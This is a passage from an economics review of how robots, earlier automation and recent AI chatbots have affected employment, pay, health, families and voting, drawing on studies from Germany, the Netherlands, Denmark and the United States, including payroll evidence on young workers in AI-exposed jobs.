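Labour market institutions may explain some of the differences between places. Areas with union membership below the median lost about three times as many manufacturing jobs as areas above it, and robots' arrival was half as likely to be the reason exposed workers there kept their jobs at the same plant. Works councils, elected bodies that represent staff inside German firms, can bargain to avoid mass layoffs. But the estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between the two sets of areas could be due to chance, and strongly unionised areas may also differ from others in ways unrelated to unions.

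Demand is another possible explanation. Most of the new service jobs were in firms that serve other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies, and they appeared in places where car plants had bought robots. Germany exports many cars, so cheaper production may have brought in more orders and more work for suppliers. But some of these jobs may not be new. If a car maker dismisses its own cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the statistics count a manufacturing job lost and a service job gained.

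Evidence from the rest of Europe is mixed. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* cites an estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate in European regions by 0.16 to 0.20 points, about half the American local effect. *Does robotization affect job quality?* reports no significant effect in European regions from 1995 to 2005. Acemoglu et al. (2025) cite several earlier papers that found losses for production workers or people with less schooling, and two, from France and Finland, that did not. Those two measured investment in equipment generally, only some of which replaces workers.

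### Deaths, injuries and mental health

Researchers have used the same map of exposure to study effects outside work. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) found that automation in the United States between 1993 and 2007 led to "substantive increases" in deaths among men and women aged 45 to 54. Drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, and their shares varied with age and sex.

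The supply of drugs is the obvious rival explanation. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* (2026) lists the overprescription of opioids from the late 1990s, the spread of fentanyl since 2013 and rising obesity among the suspected causes of America's high death rates. Fentanyl spread too late to explain deaths before 2007, but overprescription began early enough. European robot data cannot rule out overprescription, because doctors may have prescribed more opioids in the industrial towns where robots also arrived. O'Brien and colleagues examined whether the effect of robots on deaths varied with the local supply of prescription opioids. Robots and opioids may also have reinforced each other, if men who lost their jobs were more likely to misuse available pills.

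In a research brief, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien report that the harm from automation appeared smaller where the safety net was more generous and where social capital, meaning the strength of local ties and trust, was greater. States with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, so this does not prove that the benefits saved lives. It does suggest that the harm depends partly on public policy, which employers do not set.

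Robots can also make work safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found that American workplaces in areas more exposed to robots had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical gap between areas). An earlier version put the fall at about 16 per cent overall and 28 per cent in manufacturing. Yet the same areas had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. These findings are compatible because injury rates cover only people who still have jobs, while workers replaced by robots can still become depressed.

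In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers and found that a similar rise in exposure to robots cut the physical intensity of work by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent, with no significant effect on mental health. German job security may explain why these results differ from the American ones, and the results of Dauth and colleagues are consistent with that. But part of the difference may come from the method, because the American figures describe whole areas rather than individual workers.

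*Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) suggests that having a job does not always protect people from the harms of automation. It links robots to worse physical and mental health among manufacturing workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60, but not significantly among those in between. On one measure of physical health, it links robots to worse results for men and better results for women, so the findings for each sex need replication before anyone relies on them.

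### Marriage and children

Robots narrowed the gap between men's and women's incomes in exposed American areas, largely by hurting men. In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024) studied how this affected families from about 2005 to 2016. For each additional 1.9 or so robots per thousand workers (one standard deviation of exposure), divorces rose by about 9 per cent and the number of unmarried couples living together by about 10 per cent. Marriages fell by about 1 per cent, which could be chance. The overall birth rate did not change, but births within marriage fell by 12 per cent and births outside it rose by 15 per cent.

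Anelli and colleagues interpret these changes to mean that men with worse prospects became less attractive as husbands. Some of the changes may not be harms, since a woman whose income has risen relative to her husband's can more easily leave a bad marriage. The area figures also cannot show whether the couples who divorced were the ones who lost work. If settled married couples moved away, an area's families would look less stable even if nobody's marriage had changed.

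### Votes

Comparing regions can hide winners and losers within the same region, such as a robot engineer and a former assembler in one city. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore estimates each voter's exposure to robots, using voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

Anelli and colleagues estimated a voter's exposure to automation by predicting which occupations someone with that person's characteristics would probably have had before automation. They combined this with how easily machines could do the work of each occupation and how fast the country was adopting robots. They did not use the voter's current job, because a former assembler who now works in a shop would look unaffected.

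People who were more exposed were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. They were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. Support for the radical left rose too, but by only a third as much, according to PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022). The method's weakness is that its predictions rest on personal characteristics that also affect voting for other reasons. If people with little schooling moved to the right because of something else that sped up at the same time as robot adoption, that shift could appear in the results as an effect of robots.

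Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the study documents one cause among many. He suspected that anger about automation turned into support for the right partly because unions had declined, and the team was collecting data to test this. Colantone was more hopeful about remedies. He pointed out in a Bocconi University article that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to be successful and generate money that governments could redistribute.

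### Cheaper cars and people who leave

Like the comparisons between groups of workers, these estimates only compare places with each other, so they miss any gain that reaches every place, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used an economic model to add back the benefits that spread across the country through lower prices and higher profits. They estimate that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, compared with six locally, for a national total of about 400,000 jobs by 2007. They also estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered pay nationally by 0.42 per cent. These national figures depend on assumptions, including that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by 30 per cent, and they advise more caution with them than with the local ones.

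Studies that define automation more broadly than robots can find that it increases employment. *The effects of automation on worker wages* (Madon, 2025) describes research by Mann and Püttmann, who measured automation by patents and found that it raised total employment in the United States. Manufacturing lost jobs and services gained more, though areas with many routine jobs benefited less. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no loss of jobs or pay from investment in computers over the period they studied. The American results for robots are therefore a poor basis for predicting how other machines, including AI, will affect workers.

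People who move away cause a different problem, because the data describe places. If a Detroit welder finds a good job in Texas, the recovery does not appear in Detroit's figures. If the welder stays unemployed in Texas, the loss counts against Texas, and Detroit looks better by comparison. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, population loss accounted for about a quarter of the fall in the number of jobs in exposed areas, but the figure is imprecise and varies with the method. Average pay can mislead in the same way, because it can rise in a town when the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs and drop out of the average. Dauth and colleagues could check for this in Germany, where social security records follow each worker between employers and counties.

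## Following individual workers after their employer automates

A town's employment rate can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never work again. Suppose a car plant dismisses 100 welders in their fifties, and ten years later the local hospital employs 100 more nurses in their twenties. The employment rate is back where it started, but all the welders may still be out of work. National pay statistics don't show what happens to individual workers either.

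To learn whether displaced workers recover, researchers have to follow the same people across years and employers. They also have to estimate what each person would have earned without automation, because some people would have left or lost their jobs anyway. They usually do this by comparing them with similar workers whose employers did not automate at the time.

### Dutch firms that automated sooner or later

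Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, followed workers in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2016. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, asks firms each year how much they pay outside specialists to automate their work. The answers cover warehouse systems, self-service checkouts, automated customer service and much else, in every private industry except finance. The sample has about 35,600 firms, which employed around 5 million people a year. (Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported Bessen's work.)

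Firms tend to automate in bursts. In their 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues defined a spike as a year in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its average in other years. If automation normally makes up 0.4 per cent of a firm's costs, a year at 1.2 per cent or more is a spike. About 29 per cent of firms had at least one spike, and most of those had only one.

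Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that automated with workers at firms that automated at least five years later. If a firm had its spike in 2003, the comparison group worked for firms that had theirs in 2008 or later. Firms that never had a spike would have been a misleading comparison, because the workforces of automating firms were already growing about 2 percentage points a year faster. The researchers matched workers by industry, year and earnings over the previous three years. They included only people who had been with the firm for at least three years, since a firm might hire newer staff with the planned automation in mind.

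Over five years, the average worker at an automating firm lost wages worth 9 per cent of one year's pay. Estimates in drafts of the paper ranged from 8 per cent, in one version under the original title *Automatic Reaction*, to 11 per cent, in the September 2019 version. The 2020 draft estimated a loss of 10 per cent, or about €4,000, made up of 1 per cent in the year of the automation spike and 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 per cent in the following four years. The average annual loss was still growing when the follow-up ended, but some workers may have recovered, because those who left first could have found good jobs while others were only just leaving.

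Departures also rose slowly. In the fifth year, 12.5 per cent of the workers still at automating firms left, against 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. Over the five years, automation added about 13 days out of work for the average worker. Daily pay did not clearly change for people with jobs, so Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the lost earnings to days out of work.

On the 2020 draft's figures, however, lost days can explain only part of the earnings loss. Thirteen days are at most 5 per cent of a working year, and the loss was 10 per cent. Daily pay probably fell too, but by too little for the estimates to detect with confidence. The records include days worked but not hours, so shorter hours would also look like a fall in daily pay.

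The average loss also counts everyone who had been at the firm for three years, including the many who stayed. Automation gradually raised the yearly chance of leaving, with the increase reaching about 4 percentage points by the fifth year, so it probably pushed out fewer than one worker in five. If those workers bore the whole loss, they lost at least half a year's pay each, on average, though they lost less if the people who stayed also lost a little.

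Benefits replaced little of the loss, even though the Dutch system was generous. For most of this period, an eligible worker could draw unemployment insurance for up to 38 months. By the 2020 estimates, benefits replaced only about €600 of the €4,000 loss, or 15 per cent, and all of that came from unemployment insurance. Some people also retired early. Five years on, early retirement was 0.3 percentage points more common at automating firms, against a normal rate of about 1.7 per cent.

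Something else could have caused both the spending and the departures, such as a new manager who buys machines and also wants fewer staff. When Bessen and colleagues dropped firms that seemed to have changed their management, the losses became somewhat smaller, so management changes probably explain part of the effect. Dropping firms that had merged, split or restructured made little difference.

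### Older workers, small firms and computers

The losses were larger for older workers, people with a middle level of education and staff at small firms. The Public Policy Institute's *Automation and Employment* (2025), a short summary of the Dutch research, reports that at firms with fewer than 500 workers, employment was about 20 per cent lower four years after an automation spike, and wages hardly changed. At larger firms, employment did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and wages rose by about 5 per cent. Large firms have more jobs to move people into. The staff who lost most therefore worked for the employers least able to redeploy them, which supports the argument that companies lack the means to repair the harm.

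People who had joined within the previous three years lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily because they had built up fewer skills useful only at that firm. Or their employers may have hired them knowing the machines were coming.

Bessen and colleagues ran the same analysis on spikes in computer spending. Firms spent about €2,500 per worker on computers in a spike year, compared with about €400 in other years. Their workers lost no earnings, left no more often than others and were unemployed no longer. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise found that investment in computers did not reduce employment in American areas. A likely explanation is that a computer helps an office worker with many tasks, while a self-service checkout takes over most of a cashier's. But the Dutch measure of computer spending excludes software, so these results are weak evidence that AI will be equally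 harmless.

The Dutch records used in 2020 also lacked occupations, so the average combines cashiers replaced by self-checkouts with the technicians who maintain the machines. Acemoglu and colleagues separated workers by occupation in a study of Dutch firms that adopted robots between 2009 and 2020. Blue-collar workers in routine or replaceable jobs lost earnings and were less likely to be employed, while workers whom the robots affected only indirectly gained. About half of both apparent effects came from whom these firms hired rather than from the robots. Even before they bought robots, the firms were recruiting workers with better earnings prospects, especially for jobs that robots could not do.

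### The telephone operators

Dutch firms automated parts of many jobs, whereas the mechanical telephone switch took over most of a single job, that of the American telephone operator. To make a call in 1920, a customer asked an operator, who connected the line by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were women, and more than two-thirds were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. Their main employer, AT&T, was the largest employer in the country. Between 1920 and 1940, it replaced local operators in more than half of the American network with mechanical switches, which let customers dial for themselves.

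AT&T's regional companies introduced dialling at different times in similar places. Customers in Lawrence, Massachusetts, began dialling in December 1924, and those in Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, in March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences to compare operators in cities that had adopted dialling with those in cities that had not.

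Individual operators were hard to follow from one census to the next because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to them. They traced about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

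Ten years on, operators whose city had switched to dialling were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be working as telephone company operators than those in cities that kept manual exchanges. Women who had been over 25 did worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of all ages who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would have been in without the switch. The effects on younger operators' employment were smaller and less certain. Many of them would have left soon anyway, since up to 40 per cent of operators quit every year.

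The US Women's Bureau, a government agency, interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities at the time. Feigenbaum and Gross report that a year later the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some in other cities, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a while and earned less afterwards. The telephone companies had asked other local businesses to help find work for the women. Even the country's largest employer, which had planned each switch two or three years ahead, re-employed fewer than a quarter of this small group and relied on other firms to hire most of the rest.

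Girls who reached working age after the switch did better. The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and stayed down. Yet the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who had jobs did not change. Operators had held about 3 per cent of this group's jobs, and the switch removed about half of those. Typing and secretarial work grew by about 0.5 percentage points and restaurant work by 0.8, which made up for most of the loss. Women in their early twenties tended to find office jobs that paid about as well as operating had. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, for less money.

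Much of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as reinstatement, and suggest that doctors and lawyers who wanted a stenographer had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. Dialling did little to raise demand for workers. It saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone companies usually asked regulators for higher charges when they introduced it. The next generation found work even though dialling resembles what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology.

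That recovery depended on conditions that may not recur. Employers were expanding their offices and wanted young white women to staff them. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. Manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men, also adjusted less well. Wage records for the period are so thin that a fall in young women's pay of up to 10 per cent could have gone unnoticed. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the case cannot show how easily workers with fewer job openings would have coped.

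### Why mass layoffs look worse

Most research on job loss concerns plant closures and mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses at least 30 per cent of its established staff at once. In an early and much-cited American study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that displaced workers earned less even after finding new jobs, which economists call wage scarring. Later researchers also found scarring, including after mass layoffs in the Netherlands, using the same records as Bessen and colleagues. Dutch institutions therefore cannot be the only reason scarring did not clearly appear after automation.

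In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023) studied Swedish workers whose workplaces had closed. They used machine learning to find which combinations of traits went with larger losses. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost 50 per cent of a year's earnings in the year after the closure, and the equivalent of two years' earnings over seven years. The least affected tenth lost 6 per cent in the first year.

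In the 2026 version, Athey and colleagues report that losses varied as much among people of similar age and schooling as between such groups, and as much among people from the same workplace as between workplaces. The worst losses fell on workers who were already vulnerable. A company that gave everybody the same redundancy payment would therefore leave some former staff far short and pay others more than they had lost. Industry and local labour markets explained a good deal of the difference between workplaces, so Athey and colleagues suggest that help could target particular industries and places.

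The Dutch workers' average loss of 9 per cent of one year's pay is not directly comparable with the Swedish workers' average loss of two years' earnings. Everyone in the Swedish study lost a job, whereas most of the Dutch workers kept theirs, and their steady wages lower the Dutch average loss. A fairer comparison would use only the Dutch workers whom automation pushed out, who may have lost half a year's pay or more.

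Even so, automation seems to do less damage than a mass layoff, partly because workers leave more gradually. Dismissing permanent staff is expensive for Dutch firms, and new machines take time to install and master, so people leave a few at a time and compete with fewer former colleagues for local jobs. When a firm closes, all its workers need new jobs at once. Firms that close are also usually in trouble, while the Dutch firms that automated were growing faster than others.

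The telephone operators fit this explanation. The switch to dialling eliminated most of the work in a city's exchange within minutes, much as a closure would have, and a decade later the women were still in lower-paid occupations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two cases are nearly a century apart and differ in many other ways. But it favours phasing in machines over several years, as Jamie Dimon proposed for truck drivers.

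### People who were never hired

Small Dutch firms probably hired less after they automated, like the German factories that took on fewer young people. The departures of long-serving workers alone can hardly explain a 20 per cent fall in employment. The estimates of lost pay cover only people who had already been at the firm for three years, so they leave out the effect of reduced hiring.

Feigenbaum and Gross could measure the effect on people who were never hired as operators, because a census counts people whether or not they have a job. Their results for this group are reassuring about employment but less so about pay for the youngest. The results also come from a single case, in which other work that suited these people happened to be growing.

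Both studies leave out some of the groups now most concerned about AI. The Dutch survey excludes finance, and therefore banks like Cabot and Barclays, where clerical work has been shrinking. It ends in 2016 and follows each worker for only five years after the spike, so it cannot show whether a 55-year-old who lost a job ever regained their old pay. Neither study compares workers of different races. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, as some US payroll data since 2022 suggest, studies of existing staff will miss much of the harm.

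## Who has been affected by AI so far: payroll and occupation data

Payroll records can show harm that studies of existing staff miss. A payroll lists everyone a firm employs each month, so if the firm stops hiring 23-year-olds, their number falls even though nobody has lost a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow different groups of workers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The August 2026 edition has data up to June 2026, when the firms in the sample employed 19 per cent fewer people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations than they would have if those jobs had kept pace with less exposed ones.

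### Scoring an occupation's exposure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations mainly by a score from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who rated the tasks listed in the O*NET database. A task counts in full if a language model of GPT-4's generation could, on its own, let a worker do it in about half the time. It counts as half a task if the saving would need extra software built around the model. For example, if a clerk's job has 20 tasks, of which a chatbot alone could speed up 8 and extra software could speed up another 6, the job's exposure is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 55 per cent.

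Newer models can do more than GPT-4 could, so these scores are better for ranking occupations than for judging how much of a job AI can do today. The ranking matches workers' use of AI fairly well. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a correlation of about 0.67 between the scores and how much workers in each occupation use AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now sorts occupations in a similar way in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

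A clerk's job can score high whether AI helps her or replaces her. To distinguish the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks. The index counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over the whole task, and as complementary use when the user works through the task with the model. Claude itself classifies the conversations, and the index covers only Claude users.

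### Nineteen per cent below their peers

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took a fixed set of those firms and counted their full-time workers under 70 each month from January 2021. The monthly counts ranged from 3.5 to 5 million. They then divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. ADP also gives money to the Stanford laboratory where the three researchers work, and it may review their papers, but only to protect confidential information.

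Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it would be wrong to say that young workers lost 19 per cent of their jobs.

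Exposed occupations employed about 57 per cent of this age group in 2022. Job losses in those occupations lowered the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, but gains in other occupations offset about 4 of those points, so the total fell by only 2 per cent.

Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, so the records contain no sign of broad job losses from AI. However, losses confined to young workers would barely change these totals. People aged 22 to 25 made up about 7 per cent of the sample, and those of them in exposed jobs about 4 per cent, so an 11 per cent fall in the exposed group removes less than half a per cent of all jobs.

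The shortfall is growing. On the same measure it was 15 per cent in July 2025. (Earlier editions reported 13 and then 16 per cent, but those figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19.)

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly employment data for individual occupations. In the October 2026 release, employment of software developers and customer service representatives had fallen sharply among the youngest workers and grown among older ones. Employment trends differed little by age for stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI. Among home health aides, employment had grown fastest for the youngest workers.

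### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have left their employers less often since 2022, and that this drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the ones with little exposure. Hiring in the two groups diverged after 2022. Dismissals may still play some part. They also cite a study of California unemployment claims with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

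If most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring, companies cannot easily repair it, because these graduates, like Cabot's school-leavers, never had an employer that could retrain them. Nobody can identify them, since the data show only how many young people are missing from exposed jobs.

How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by the share of Claude use that automated tasks. For each standard deviation increase in that share, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among people aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30. For older workers, the difference was 2 points or less. Use that complemented workers had no clear link to young people's employment, but it was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

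One explanation is that AI can more easily replace textbook knowledge than knowledge gained through practice. A new accountant may know the tax rules as well as a senior partner does, but the partner knows which clients' figures to doubt. Growth was slower for young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. But that link is no longer significant after controlling for the share of workers with degrees, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

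Pay has hardly changed. The real base pay of young people starting in exposed jobs has stayed about the same relative to those in other jobs. The records leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed occupations. Even so, this differs from what Acemoglu and Restrepo found for earlier machines, which cut the pay of the groups they displaced. It may be too early to see a fall in pay, since employers seldom cut wages quickly.

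### What else could explain the shortfall

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily in the pandemic then stopped. To test whether such changes explain the weaker growth in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a simpler comparison between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Before adjustment, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. The gap is still 18 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and 15 to 17 points after adjusting for remote work. Excluding technology firms, or all computer occupations, changes it little. The interest-rate test is the weakest of these because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020,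 mostly in industries that make goods. Offices may have responded differently in 2022.

The shortfall shrinks much more after controlling for education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021 rather than 2018, it fell from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The smaller figures may be closer to AI's effect if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education or something else hurt the market for them. But if AI replaces exactly the work that graduates do, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Exposed and less exposed jobs also diverge among occupations with few graduates, and there the divergence extends to workers up to age 30, which counts against poor schooling as the whole explanation.

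Employment trends in exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT. Many office staff could work from home during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning relative employment to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, and a return to normal cannot explain them because they took relative employment below that level.

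But AI may not explain all of the later fall either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. The Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. A delayed effect is more plausible than an immediate one, because few firms had reorganised their work around chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release.

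National surveys show a weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths among the youngest workers was about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, and the true figure could be zero. The comparable gap in the ADP records was 13 points. The results were similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. They differed most for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for part of the difference.

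Another part may come from the firms in the ADP sample, which are larger than average, with few employing under ten people. If new small firms hired young people whom larger firms turned away, ADP's records would miss those jobs. The evidence is therefore fairly good that young people lost ground in white-collar industries, but the size of the shortfall in the whole economy is much less certain. In a plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that neither their paper nor any other single study is definitive evidence of AI's effects.

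### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

ADP's records do not name the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer young people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could do this for Denmark. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not.

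In Denmark, two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no measurable effect on users' earnings or hours, even among people who used them every day. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce total employment, hiring or the employment of young workers more than other workplaces did.

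The Danish findings are the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. If chatbots had let firms do without junior staff, the firms that adopted them should have cut back first. Denmark is a reasonable comparison for the United States because Danish workers adopted chatbots about as quickly and Danish firms can hire and dismiss staff almost as freely.

AI may still have hurt young Danes in ways the comparison misses. About 40 per cent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the "non-adopters" had partly adopted AI. A manager who expects AI to do a junior's work next year might also leave the post empty now, without having bought any software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both this problem and the difficulty of measuring adoption. In their data, exposed young workers did worst in the states where people use Claude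 most, but those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish records stop in December 2024, so they cannot show whether firms that adopted AI have cut junior hiring since then. The American shortfall grew from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026.

The researchers did find that the work itself was changing. About 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the technology where employers promoted it, and about 8 per cent where employers did not. The new tasks included checking AI output and drafting rules for its use, which are examples of reinstatement. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of the job. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than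 those of other employed workers. Too few users switched to raise the average, and people who pick up new tools early might have done well anyway.

### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for AI's effects across the whole economy. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of Americans working in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In 2026 the Yale team again found only a modest effect on employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. People in highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer.

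Yale's findings are consistent with the ADP results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no broad job losses, and a loss of less than half a per cent of jobs over three and a half years would be hard to see in the national mix of occupations. The Yale findings are evidence against predictions of mass displacement, at least so far.

The results for graduates are harder to reconcile. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly survey that produces the US unemployment rate. They reasoned that the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI to affect new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher that summer than in earlier ones, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people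 who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

However, employment in exposed jobs can fall without unemployment rising. A graduate who wanted to be a software developer but works in a warehouse has lost out, but is not unemployed. Over the same period, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent, so some who could not get office jobs may have taken other work. That would resemble what happened to American teenagers after the telephone companies stopped hiring operators, when more of them became waitresses, for lower pay.

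A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, which is a reason for caution in attributing the falls to AI.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise the findings in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million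 jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of white-collar jobs in 2026, about 31.9 million, and the roughly 33.4 million there would have been if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate the researchers assumed. Spread over the years since 2019, the gap amounts to about 0.7 per cent a year, so if white-collar employment would have grown that much more slowly even without AI, AI would not explain any of the gap. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of it.

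Their figures on job advertisements relate more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. That fits the payroll evidence, although firms can advertise jobs they do not intend to fill.

### Young women and young men

Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, 65 per cent of women work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with about 51 per cent of men, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In the most exposed fifth, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release and young men's by 2.5 per cent.

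Most of that difference does not seem to come from AI. Young women's employment grew 2 points a year more slowly than men's in the most exposed jobs, but it also grew 1.4 points more slowly in the least exposed fifth, where AI can do little (1.3 per cent a year against 2.7). The Lab concludes that AI affects young women more mainly because more of them do exposed work. Men without degrees bore the largest losses from robots, so a scheme designed around former factory workers would reach few of the people whom AI is likely to affect.

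### Who could cope with losing a job

Exposure and hiring data leave out how much a person would suffer if the job went. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity to estimate this for 356 occupations, which cover about 96 per cent of American workers. It combines four things that research on job loss has linked to easier or harder recoveries:

- *Savings.* Someone with money in the bank can wait for a suitable job. The index uses the typical worker's cash and investments minus unsecured debts, and leaves out homes, cars and businesses.
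- *Transferable skills.* The index compares the skills in each occupation with those in every other one, and gives more weight to occupations that are large or growing.
- *Local jobs.* Workers in densely populated job markets have more employers to choose from.
- *Age.* Older workers find it harder to get new jobs, so a large share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score.

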